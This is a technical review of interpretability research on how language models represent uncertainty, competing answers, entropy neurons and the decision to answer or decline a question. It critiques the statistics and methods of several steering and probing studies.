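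Rivalry was stronger for the high-entropy questions at most layers, but the difference was significant only at layer 0 (p = 5.3 × 10⁻²⁶) and layer 12 (p = 5.8 × 10⁻⁵) in a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be lower than in another. Harshavardhan concludes that uncertainty causes competition between features at an early encoding stage and in the middle of the network.

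These p-values make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The 300 features form 44,850 pairs, and the test treats each pair as a separate observation. But all the correlations in a group come from the same 200 questions, and each feature appears in 299 pairs, so a few unusual questions could shift thousands of correlations together. The differences are also probably small. If the test used every pair, the p-values imply that a random high-entropy pair has a lower correlation than a random low-entropy pair about 52% of the time at layer 0 and 51% at layer 12. With no difference, it would be 50%. A fairer test would shuffle the "high" and "low" labels among the 400 questions many times and count how often the gap in rivalry scores is at least as large as the original one.

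The result at layer 0 is hard to interpret as uncertainty about an answer. Harshavardhan describes this layer as coming before any attention or MLP processing. If so, the activation at the last position depends only on the last token, not on the rest of the question. Even if the activation came from just after the first layer, the model would have had little chance to recall any candidate answers. A difference in wording between the two groups seems a more likely explanation.

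PopQA makes such a difference quite likely. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced the dataset, building its 14,000 questions from 16 kinds of relationship, such as occupation, director and colour, with a separate template for each. The models it tested were much more accurate on some kinds than on others. On kinds with few possible answers, they often guessed the most common one, such as "red" for colour. Sorting questions by entropy therefore probably also sorts them by kind. Features for different kinds of question would then be negatively correlated without competing, as in the earlier example of rivers and composers. Harshavardhan says that using a single dataset kept the question format and answer type constant, but keeping them constant would require comparing high- and low-entropy questions of the same kind.

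The entropy measure is also poor at finding rival answers. If ten answers began with "Canberra" and ten with "Sydney", H would be only 0.23, and the study would class the question as unambiguous. An equal split among four answers would still give only 0.46. A question needs at least nine different first words in 20 answers to score above 0.7. Most questions in the high-entropy group are therefore likely to be ones where the model was guessing or phrased its answers in many ways, and a question with a clear conflict between two answers would usually end up in the comparison group.

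The features raise a smaller concern. The autoencoders come from a collection that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gemma Scope*. They trained the 2B model's autoencoders on its base version, but the rivalry study used the instruction-tuned version. These autoencoders also set a feature to zero unless it passes a learned threshold, while the formula in the rivalry study keeps every positive value. If the code followed that formula, many weak features would have counted as active.

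### Does steering along a rival pair change the answer?

For a causal test, Harshavardhan took the 20 strongest rival pairs at layer 10 and steered along the difference between the two features' decoder directions:

v = (d(A) − d(B)) / |d(A) − d(B)|

Adding the rival direction at the last token with a strength of 5 changed the output for an average of 20% of 50 high-entropy prompts, compared with 14% for a random direction. The rival direction had the larger effect for 15 of the 20 pairs at this strength and for 14 at a strength of 10. Its advantage weakened further at a strength of 20.

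That is ten changed outputs out of 50 instead of seven, a modest effect, as the paper acknowledges. If the 20 pairs were independent, chance would produce 15 or more wins about 2% of the time and 14 or more about 6% of the time. The control was the average of ten random unit vectors, rescaled to length 1. That average is a single random direction, so it is a weaker check than ten separate controls.

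Layer 10 is also an odd place for the test. Harshavardhan chose it because the gap between the two groups' rivalry scores was largest there, but it wasn't one of the two layers with a significant difference. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the layers where Harshavardhan claims to have located uncertainty.

A bigger problem is that the study counted any change in the output as a success. If A and B support rival answers, adding v should raise A's answer relative to B's, and subtracting v should do the opposite. The study didn't measure this. It identifies the pair with the largest effect only by number, as features 10740 and 2786, so a reader can't tell whether either relates to a candidate answer. Real feature directions may also disturb a model more than random ones, whether or not the features are rivals, so steering along the difference between two unrelated features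 would have been a better comparison.

### A rivalry score for a single prompt

Correlations across prompts cannot be calculated from a single prompt, so Harshavardhan used a different measure to predict whether an individual answer was correct. For each of the 400 questions, Harshavardhan took the 50 most active features at layer 10, calculated the cosine between each pair of their decoder directions, and used the 5th percentile of these cosines as the score. This score predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for softmax confidence, the probability of the model's most likely token.

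The new score measures the geometry of the decoder, not suppression between features. Two features with opposite decoder directions partly cancel each other when both are active, but neither necessarily makes the other less active. Rival answers also might not have opposite directions. The example directions for "Canberra" and "Sydney" have a cosine of +0.6 because both cities are Australian, so a search for negative cosines would miss them.

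An AUROC of 0.689 still means that the set of active features carries some information about correctness. Some of that information may be about the kind of question, since some kinds are easier than others. Leaving out questions with intermediate entropy probably also made prediction easier for both methods. The paper doesn't report whether adding the rivalry score to softmax confidence improves predictions, which would be a more useful result.

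### Directions for four kinds of doubt

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, took another approach. Instead of looking for rival answers, they looked for directions that represent reasons to be unsure. They distinguish ambiguity, incompleteness (missing information), conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. Their method builds on the Jacobian lens, which assigns a direction to each word in the vocabulary:

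1. Start with published lists of 61 words that express uncertainty and 348 that express certainty. A separate language model assigns each word to one of the four categories.
2. Remove words longer than one token and use the Jacobian lens to find a direction for each remaining word.
3. In each category, average the uncertainty directions and the certainty directions separately, then subtract the second average from the first.
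4. Adjust the four resulting directions so that they are at right angles.

For example, the conflicting-evidence direction points towards words such as "contradictory" and "inconclusive" and away from words such as "conclusive" and "unambiguously". Subtracting the certainty words removes what the two lists have in common. If B is the matrix whose columns are the four directions, the last step calculates

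U = B(BᵀB)^(−1/2)

which, unlike the orthogonal split described earlier, treats all the directions alike. The space that the columns of U span is the U-Space.

The conflicting-evidence direction represents the idea of a conflict, which is different from two components supporting rival answers. A model might represent that two sources disagree without strongly supporting either source's answer. Its components might also support rival answers without the model representing that conflict in a form it could put into words.

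#### The cone score

The U-Lens reads an activation by projecting it onto the four directions, which gives four coordinates, α. Adding the coordinates together would make a poor measure of total uncertainty, because an activation that points towards ambiguity and away from incompleteness could get a total of zero. Braun and colleagues instead rescale α to length 1, double it, and apply the softplus function to each coordinate:

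s = log(1 + e^(2α/|α|))

The cone score is the length of the vector s. Softplus turns negative numbers into small positive ones, so a negative coordinate can't subtract from a positive one when the method combines them. The table shows this with made-up coordinates.

| Coordinates before rescaling | Sum | Cone score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2.44 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.92 |
| (1, −3, 0, 0) | −2 | 1.45 |
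| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2.63 |
| (−1, −1, −1, −1) | −4 | 0.63 |

The protection is incomplete. In the third row, the first coordinate is still 1, but the score falls from 2.44 to 1.45 because a large negative coordinate takes up most of the length when α is rescaled. The rescaling also discards the signal's overall strength, so (0.1, 0, 0, 0) has the same cone score as (1, 0, 0, 0). Because the score depends on an activation's direction within the U-Space, it can't distinguish several strong forms of doubt from several weak ones in the same proportions.

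#### Does the model itself separate the four categories?

The researchers chose the categories and the words, and step 4 guarantees that the directions are at right angles, so the construction alone can't show that a model makes these distinctions. To test this, Braun and colleagues wrote 12 pairs of prompts for each category. The two prompts in a pair were nearly identical, but only one had that category's problem, and neither used words for uncertainty. In one pair, each prompt gave an account's opening balance from a ledger and from an audited statement. The two figures conflicted in one prompt (4,200 and 3,900 pounds) and matched in the other (both 4,200 pounds).

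They calculated the difference between the two versions' average activations in Qwen3.5-27B and used the Jacobian lens to find the words closest to each difference. Out of about 248,000 vocabulary items, "ambiguous" ranked second for ambiguity, and "controversial" ranked second for conflicting evidence. The top words for general uncertainty were "dubious" and "suspicious". For incompleteness, most of the top words were Chinese expressions for being unable to do something, even though the prompts were in English.

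This is good evidence that the differences carry meaning that didn't come from the researchers' word lists. The match to any one word was weak, though. The best cosines were between 0.09 and 0.12, compared with about 0.06 for random directions, so no single word accounts for more than about 1.5% of a direction's squared length.

The directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence also overlapped heavily, with cosines of 0.51, 0.60 and 0.65, where unrelated directions would have cosines near zero. Each direction therefore accounts for between 26% and 42% of another's squared length. This suggests that the model represents something common to all three, perhaps that the question can't be answered as it stands, along with something specific to each. Each category had only 12 pairs, so noise in the averages may have made the overlap look smaller than it is.

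#### How well does the U-Lens predict errors?

Braun and colleagues get a single measure of uncertainty by multiplying the cone score at the end of a model's reasoning by the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions during the reasoning. They tested this measure on three open reasoning models with 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering mathematics, graduate-level subjects and general knowledge.

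Longer responses were more likely to be wrong, and length alone predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.686. To find out what the other measures add beyond length, the researchers sorted the responses into ten groups by length and calculated the AUROC within each group.

| AUROC among responses of similar length | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B | Magistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.521 | 0.527 | 0.523 |
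| Average token entropy | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.658 | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| Cone score alone | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| U-Lens (cone score × entropy) | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |

In the main comparison, the U-Lens beat the strongest other method by 0.022, 0.019 and 0.047 on the three models. Its consistent gain over entropy alone suggests that the directions carry information that the output distribution doesn't. The U-Lens can work even when the reasoning trace contains none of the uncertainty words. This was true of 77% of Gemma 4's traces, and the AUROC on those traces was 0.686.

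The U-Lens's advantage is less consistent without the adjustment for response length. It had the highest AUROC only on Qwen3.5, and on Magistral it did worse than response length (0.657 against 0.678). Linear probes trained on labelled answers can also do better than the U-Lens on new questions from the benchmark they were trained on. After the adjustment for length, one reached 0.72 to 0.77 on such questions, but only 0.59 to 0.64 on the other benchmarks. The U-Lens seems most useful when no labelled answers are available for the task.

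These results all use a single combined score, so they don't test whether the four categories are right. Braun and colleagues support the categories mostly with examples. In one, a manual specified 40 newton metres for some bolts and a service bulletin from the same month specified 55. Qwen3.5 recommended 55 without hedging, and the researchers traced the conflicting-evidence coordinate through the response. They wrote each example to bring out one category, so a larger test would need people to interpret the coordinates without knowing each prompt's category.

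The steering results are also examples, all from Qwen3.5. When the researchers added one of the four directions while the model read a simple question, it became hesitant or lost confidence in its answer. When they added the ambiguity direction to 50 tokens in the middle of its reasoning, it began to doubt that passage. This suggests that the directions can affect behaviour, but the paper gives no success rates. The interventions were also large. Each addition was between 3% and 17% of the activation's length and was repeated at 23 layers, so the total could exceed the length of the original activation. A comparison with matched random directions would show how much of the hesitation comes from the meaning of the directions and how much from the disturbance. Even if the meaning explained all of it, the result would show only that the model can be made to doubt an answer, since none of the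 four directions supports a particular competing answer.

### Entropy neurons: uncertainty without a rival

A model can also become less certain when no other answer gains support. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how a few neurons in the last MLP layer do this. These entropy neurons have unusually large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits.

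Entropy neurons write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so what they write has almost no direct effect on any token's logit. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions in its 768-dimensional activations. The final normalisation divides the whole activation by a measure of its size, so when an entropy neuron makes the activation longer, the parts that determine the logits shrink. This moves all the logits closer together without changing their order.

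Suppose an activation supports only answer A, so that A, B and C have logits of 8, 0 and 0. Its entropy is 0.01 nats. Now add a fourth direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero, and suppose the final normalisation always rescales the activation to length 8. If an entropy neuron adds 31 units in the fourth direction, the activation becomes (8, 0, 0, 31), which is about four times as long. After normalisation, the logits are 2, 0 and 0. A's probability falls from nearly 1 to 0.79, and the entropy rises to 0.67 nats. This is close to the 0.74 nats in the earlier example, where A and B were both strong, but here B has gained no support.

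Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation in GPT-2 Small by fixing each neuron at its average activation, with the normalisation either allowed to change or frozen. Freezing the normalisation removed much of the effect that six entropy neurons had on the model's loss, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and LLaMA2 models with up to 7 billion parameters.

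The neurons seem to hedge against confident mistakes. One neuron in GPT-2 Small made the model's predictions slightly worse when the model was right, but reduced the penalty when it was confidently wrong. The effect was largest on repeated text, where the model can predict the next token by copying. When the researchers kept the neuron's activation from rising above its usual level during the repetition, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. Disabling the attention heads that do the copying made the neuron less active. The same heads therefore push the model to copy and help activate a neuron that reduces the model's confidence in the copy.

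*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this more drastically by retraining GPT-2 models to work without normalisation. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating any of three entropy neurons increased the loss. In the version without normalisation, ablating the same neurons had no effect, and the model was overconfident, with an average output entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. Retraining with normalisation left in place also weakened the neurons' effect, so removing normalisation may not explain the whole change, but the effect disappeared completely only in the version without it.

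Methods that split an activation by source usually hold the normalisation fixed so that the contributions add up. This hides the effect that entropy neurons have through the normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found that, for attention heads in GPT-2 Small, estimates made with the normalisation fixed differed from the true direct effects by 49% of the average effect.

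#### Can entropy neurons change the answer?

Dividing every logit by the same number can't change which one is highest. Real entropy neurons are less tidy. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is" and fixed the entropy neurons at their average activations. In Phi-1.5, a small open model, this made the following share of answers switch to the false one in the prompt:

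| Original answer | Entropy neurons fixed | Random neurons fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the model's memory | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Matched neither memory nor prompt | 2.5% | 0.3% |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons restrain copying from the context. The direction of the effect fits the finding in GPT-2 Small that copying activates one of these neurons. But the switches were rare, and most came from answers that hadn't matched the model's memory, so they give little evidence that memory overrode the prompt. The switch rate was higher in Llama-3-8B, at 6.2%. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, more answers changed than for about 91% and 92.5% of random sets of neurons, respectively, which is weaker evidence than for the other models. Since uniform scaling preserves the order of the logits, the switches probably came from small direct effects on particular tokens. The team didn't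 require large output weights when selecting neurons, so some may have worked differently from the ones in GPT-2 Small.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) concludes that entropy neurons can't explain why base models and their post-trained versions differ in confidence. It found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, in both. The conclusion may be too strong, because post-training could change how active the neurons are without changing their weights.

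Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move the output towards or away from the frequencies of tokens in the training data. When a model is unsure, its predictions tend to resemble those frequencies. Some of the probability given to other tokens may therefore reflect how common they are rather than evidence for them in the question.

High entropy can come from two strong rivals, from weak support for every answer, or from one well-supported answer whose logits the model has scaled down. If there is a strong rival, removing the leading answer's component would reveal it, as in the earlier three-answer example. B and C would instead rise equally, to one third each, if the model had only scaled down its confidence in A. Researchers could find suitable questions by sampling many answers to each question and keeping those where two answers make up nearly all the samples. The rivalry study's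 entropy threshold would have put these questions in the low-uncertainty group.

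## How do answering and declining compete?

When a model can't recall an answer, it can guess or decline. Researchers call declining for lack of knowledge "epistemic abstention", to distinguish it from refusing a harmful request. Declining is an output like any other, so a component that favours it can compete with one that favours answering.

One popular explanation for confident false answers is that the tendency to answer outweighs a signal that the model doesn't know. The output probabilities can't confirm this, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The first word of an answer and a refusal word such as "Unfortunately" could have logits of 6 and 4, or of 2 and 0, and their relative probabilities would be the same. But in the second case there is hardly any signal to outweigh. The model may never have formed one, or something may have suppressed it. This matters for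 reducing false answers, because strengthening the signal only helps if it exists.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for sparse autoencoder features that indicate whether Gemma 2 models recognise a name. They asked the models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

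They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's score for known names was

s = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

and its score for unknown names was the reverse. They ranked features by their worst score across the four types of name, so the top features had to work for all of them. The best ones were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan", and the top unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men".

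The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the features also affected the chat version. When the researchers added the unknown-name direction, Gemma 2 2B declined almost 100% of questions about unknown names, whatever the type. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, the model declined to say when Wilson Brown, an invented player, was born, but with the known-name direction added, it called him a baseball player born on August 1, 1994. Adding the unknown-name direction made it decline to say where LeBron James was born.

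These interventions were large, adding vectors about twice as long as the original activation. Their effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The near-total refusal rate is still informative because Ferrando and colleagues counted only recognisable statements that information was missing, which random damage is unlikely to produce.

The two directions also changed how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads in later layers carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced that attention even when the name was known. This direction therefore suppresses the answer partly by limiting the facts that reach the end of the prompt. When a model declines for this reason, its final activation may contain little support for any answer, so it may show no conflict between answering and declining.

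Another result better fits the idea of an outweighed signal. Among questions that the chat model Gemma 2B had tried to answer, one feature at the end of the prompt predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this feature is active on statements about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. So some sign of not knowing was often present when the model answered wrongly, though an AUROC of 0.732 is consistent with many errors occurring without it.

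### A default that familiarity switches off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread) gives the most detailed account of declining, using attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, the model produced an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

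The graphs suggest the following steps:

1. The conversation format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question.
2. A name activates "unfamiliar name" features by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. In parallel, features related to sport push the model to name a sport.
4. If the model recognises the name, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active and suppress the "can't answer" features.

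Step 4 happens for Michael Jordan, and the model answers "Basketball". Without that step, as with Michael Batkin, the push towards an apology is stronger than the push towards naming a sport. The two therefore compete at the output in the Batkin prompt, although the weaker one supports sports in general and not one particular answer.

The team tested this account by changing the features. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Inhibiting them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

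This account may also explain an error the model made without any intervention. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image classification that Karpathy did not write. When the user asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name one. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the team inhibited these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to answer.

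In the Karpathy case, familiarity with the name weakened the signal for declining before it could compete with the signal for answering. The circuit seems to respond in much the same way to recognising a name and knowing the particular fact, even though the model can recognise a name without knowing the fact.

Some of Lindsey and colleagues' results fit less well. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline on the Jordan prompt. Most of the successful interventions needed strengths well above the features' natural activations, which suggests that the graphs capture only part of the mechanism. Attribution graphs also can't directly explain why a feature stayed inactive, which is the main question about a false answer. The team worked around this by comparing prompts. They studied only a handful of examples from one model, so their results can't show how often hallucinations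 arise this way.

### Is declining the default in other models?

Not knowing an answer apparently isn't enough to make Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, decline a question. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked it 784 questions. It answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. All the declined questions were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all the refusals opened by mentioning its knowledge cutoff. It never declined questions about obscure older facts, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong.

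Kazei concludes that answering is the default in this model and that a cue such as a recent date triggers declining. A sparse autoencoder partly supports this, since it contained several features specific to refusals but none comparable for wrong answers. However, it captured only about half of the variance in these activations, so it could easily have missed such a feature.

Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Qwen declined about a third of the ones it failed, and Gemma 2 2B was in between. All three had similar overall accuracy. Kazei suggests that post-training sets whether a model answers or declines by default, since Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it tended to get confidently wrong. This seems plausible, and it would explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku guesses a sport outside a conversation but apologises inside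 one. Kazei found no mention of similar training in the technical reports for Qwen3 and Gemma, but Ferrando and colleagues quote the Gemma 2 report describing data that encourages refusals. The models may therefore differ in how much of this training they received or how it was done.

Kazei also steered Qwen at the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything. The table shows results for 30 questions that Qwen had originally answered wrongly and 30 that it had declined. A strength of 0.9 means the added vector was 0.9 times as long as the average activation.

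| Original response | Change | Opened like a refusal | Ended as a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | None | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong answer | 0.9 towards declining | 97% | 30% |
| Refusal | None | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | 1.2 towards answering | 0% | 17% |

Most of the steered replies in the second row began with a word such as "As" and then gave an answer anyway. Forcing the model to start with that word, without changing any activations, had about the same result. The direction therefore mainly controls the opening, and the model then continues as it normally would from there.

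In the last row, 23 of the 30 former refusals became wrong answers and only two became correct ones, so declining rarely suppressed a correct answer in this model.

#### Can a model recognise an unfamiliar name and still not decline?

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented names. Before the model had written anything, a linear probe distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The concentration of neuron activity also distinguished famous names from obscure real ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.96, so the models weren't just reacting to strange spellings.

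The models then gave 2,520 responses about athletes, two-thirds of them about people who were obscure or invented. They declined twice and hedged once. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which probably discouraged declining, but the result shows that a model can represent unfamiliarity very clearly without declining or hedging.

Familiarity was also a poor guide to accuracy. Under strict marking, the largest model answered correctly in all five attempts for 19 of 42 famous athletes, and the smallest did so for none. More lenient marking raised these figures to 33 and 6. The smallest model recognised famous athletes almost perfectly but got most of their details wrong, the same gap as in the Karpathy example.

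### Do not knowing and refusing harm share a direction?

If a single direction controlled all refusals, changing how readily a model admits ignorance might also change how it responds to harmful requests. Three studies from 2026 computed difference-in-means directions for both kinds of refusal and got quite different results.

| Study | Models | Cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most |
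| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.19 between the most effective layers |
| Son and colleagues | Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.70–0.79 at the best layer |

In the workshop paper *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan concludes that refusing for safety and admitting not knowing don't depend on the same main direction. Smaller checks on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B gave cosines of −0.04 and 0.12 between the two directions. Intervening on the safety direction also didn't significantly change how often Llama admitted not knowing.

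Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built 64 pairs of questions for each direction. The questions in each pair differed only by a short phrase. For the not-knowing direction, one question might ask who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the other who wrote an invented novel. Adding this direction in the middle layers made Qwen3-4B decline more, and subtracting it made the model decline less. Steering along either the not-knowing or the safety direction also affected the other kind of refusal, so the small overlap between the two directions may still matter. Directions from loosely matched questions had weaker effects.

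Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, also matched prompts across the two kinds of refusal. Each of their 213 sets contained two requests that a model should decline, one about something that doesn't exist and one about something sensitive, with an answerable version of each. They kept only sets on which all six models declined and answered as intended.

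This filter may explain much of the disagreement. Within each pair, one prompt always led to a refusal and the other never did, so both directions should include whatever prepares the model to decline. The researchers decoded what the two directions had in common and found that it promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret". Itai and colleagues instead contrasted real names with invented ones, whether or not the model declined, so their direction contains more of the reason for declining and less of the refusal itself. The matched templates could also inflate the overlap. A model may decline to find an invented person's phone number partly on privacy grounds, which would make that example a safety refusal too.

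Son and colleagues describe the shared part as dominant because each direction's projection on the line midway between the two was 0.92 to 0.95. Even two unrelated directions at right angles would have a projection of 0.71 on that line, so the cosines between the two directions are a clearer measure. A probe trained on safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, so the two are not interchangeable.

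A low cosine doesn't prove that two mechanisms are separate either. Kazei found three directions for declining in Qwen that were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet pushing hard enough along any of them produced the same refusal openings. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports geometrically distinct directions for several kinds of refusal. Steering along any of them raised the refusal rate by about the same amount, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased the refusal. Different reasons for declining may therefore have separate directions early on but lead to the same few opening words.

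### Does a late warning lose to an early commitment?

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested the idea of an outweighed signal on ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured the balance between answering and declining just before the model's first word:

Δ = highest logit of any token that starts an answer − highest logit of any token that starts a refusal

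Commitment here means that Δ is zero or more, and this criterion matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it still pointed towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

The researchers then split Δ into contributions from each attention head and MLP. In one example from a Qwen model, contributions from earlier layers pushed towards answering, and those from later layers pushed towards declining but left Δ at +3.25. Nguyen and colleagues report the same pattern in all ten models and conclude that the warning is often too weak to overturn the commitment already built up.

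How they labelled the components complicates this conclusion. They multiplied each component's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. Some made-up contributions to Δ show how this labelling can go wrong.

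| Component | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | Gate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable "don't know" signal | 0 | −3 | Open | Commitment-promoting |
| A push to decline, strongest when an answer exists | −3 | −1 | Closed | Abstention-promoting |
| A push to guess, strongest when no answer exists | +1 | +3 | Closed | Abstention-promoting |

The reliable signal gets the opposite of the correct label, because keeping it helps the model decide correctly. Nguyen and colleagues note that the labels reflect the difference between the two kinds of question, not the sign of the contribution. But this makes the labels poor evidence of which components signal that a question is unanswerable. It might also explain why multiplying the "abstention-promoting" components by up to 1,000 hardly reduced answers to unanswerable questions. If these components carried a correct signal that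 was just too weak, amplifying it should have helped.

The practical result doesn't depend on how the components are labelled. A small classifier trained on the selected components' activations was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than Δ at deciding whether to answer, and the approach also worked on models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. The models therefore had useful information about answerability that their final preference didn't fully reflect. This is consistent with a stronger signal to answer outweighing a warning signal, but also with a single noisy signal and a badly placed cut-off.

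### Two forces or one threshold?

An informal experiment with Llama-2-13b-chat shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations. The prompts came from users who sounded either certain or uncertain about a fact. The model matched the user's style 97.5% of the time when the user sounded certain, but only 57.5% of the time when the user sounded uncertain. It replied confidently to the remaining uncertain users. The researcher interpreted this as a competition between a drive towards confidence and the model's own uncertainty.

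A simpler possible explanation for the behaviour is that a user may be unsure about something the model has learned, in which case a confident reply is appropriate. The experiment measured whether the model copied the user's tone, which gives little evidence of whether it had learned the answer.

The internal evidence came from activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt's run into another's. Patching the same layers could make the model sound certain (a score of 1.0, meaning a complete switch) or uncertain (0.9). The researcher inferred that confidence and uncertainty compete in these layers, and took the higher score as a sign that confidence is stronger.

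Suppose the model replies confidently whenever a margin plus some random noise is above zero. If the noise follows a standard normal distribution, the observed rates require a margin of 1.96 for certain users and −0.19 for uncertain ones. Two quite different stories give those numbers:

| Explanation | Certain user | Uncertain user |
|---|---|---|
| One signal of the user's certainty, plus a fixed bias | 0.885 + 1.075 = 1.96 | 0.885 − 1.075 = −0.19 |
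| A drive towards confidence, minus an opposing doubt | 1.96 − 0 = 1.96 | 1.96 − 2.15 = −0.19 |

Patching a whole layer copies everything in it. Under either explanation, the margin moves from 1.96 to −0.19 or back, so the patching scores should be the same. High scores in late layers are also expected, because little computation remains that could undo the change. A control that patched between formal and informal prompts had its strongest effects in the same half of the network. The gap between 1.0 and 0.9 doesn't measure the strength of either force.

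In this example the two explanations are the same equation, because a drive that never changes is equivalent to a threshold. The two-force explanation differs from the threshold explanation only if each force can vary while the other stays fixed. The steering results of Itai and colleagues don't establish that they can. Adding the not-knowing direction made Qwen3-4B decline more answerable questions as well as more unanswerable ones, and shifting a single threshold would do the same.

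A better test would vary the reasons to answer and the reasons to doubt independently. For example, questions could ask about famous or obscure people, and about facts the model does or doesn't reliably recall. Researchers could then look for a familiarity component that tracks how famous the person is and a doubt component that tracks failure to recall the fact, and change each separately. If both are strong on a question about an obscure detail of a famous person's life, removing the doubt component should make the model answer more often, and removing the familiarity component should make it decline more often. Researchers could also measure the decision by having the model choose between standing by an answer and withdrawing it, as in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), instead of relying on its tone.

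The Claude 3.5 Haiku experiments come closer to this test than whole-layer patching, because they changed the "known answer" features separately. But those features work by suppressing the "can't answer" features. So in the Karpathy example, the strong push to answer and the weak push to decline were not independent, because familiarity with the name contributed to both.

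## Are uncertainty, correctness and commitment separate directions?

When a model is more certain of an answer, the answer is more likely to be right, and the model is more likely to keep it when given the option to withdraw it. Because uncertainty, correctness and commitment are correlated, a direction found by sorting activations by one of them will often predict the other two. If a model represents them separately, researchers should be able to change one without changing the others.

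Correctness differs from uncertainty and commitment because it depends on the world outside the model. Uncertainty is a property of the model's output distribution, and commitment concerns what the model does with its answer. An activation can only contain signals that tend to accompany correct answers, such as familiarity with the subject, so a "correctness direction" predicts whether an answer will be marked correct.

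### What does a cosine near zero show?

Probe directions that are nearly at right angles are weak evidence that two properties are separate, though studies often argue this way. For example, suppose activations have two entries, a and b, which vary around zero with a correlation of 0.8. One property is present when a is positive and the other when b is positive. The directions that identify these properties exactly are at right angles, yet the properties agree in about 80% of activations.

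The best probe for the first property uses only a, with weights (1, 0), and the best probe for the second uses only b, with weights (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. The differences in means point along (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), with a cosine of 0.98. The two directions therefore look separate or nearly the same depending on the method, even though the activations are the same.

Noise can also pull a cosine towards zero, because a badly estimated direction is partly random. Better evidence comes from changing one property and checking whether the other changes, or from testing whether one measure still predicts its outcome after controlling for the other.

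### Sorting features by doubt and by error

In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for separate sparse autoencoder features for uncertainty and correctness in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used four-option questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and measured uncertainty as the entropy over the four answer letters. They counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the middle half.

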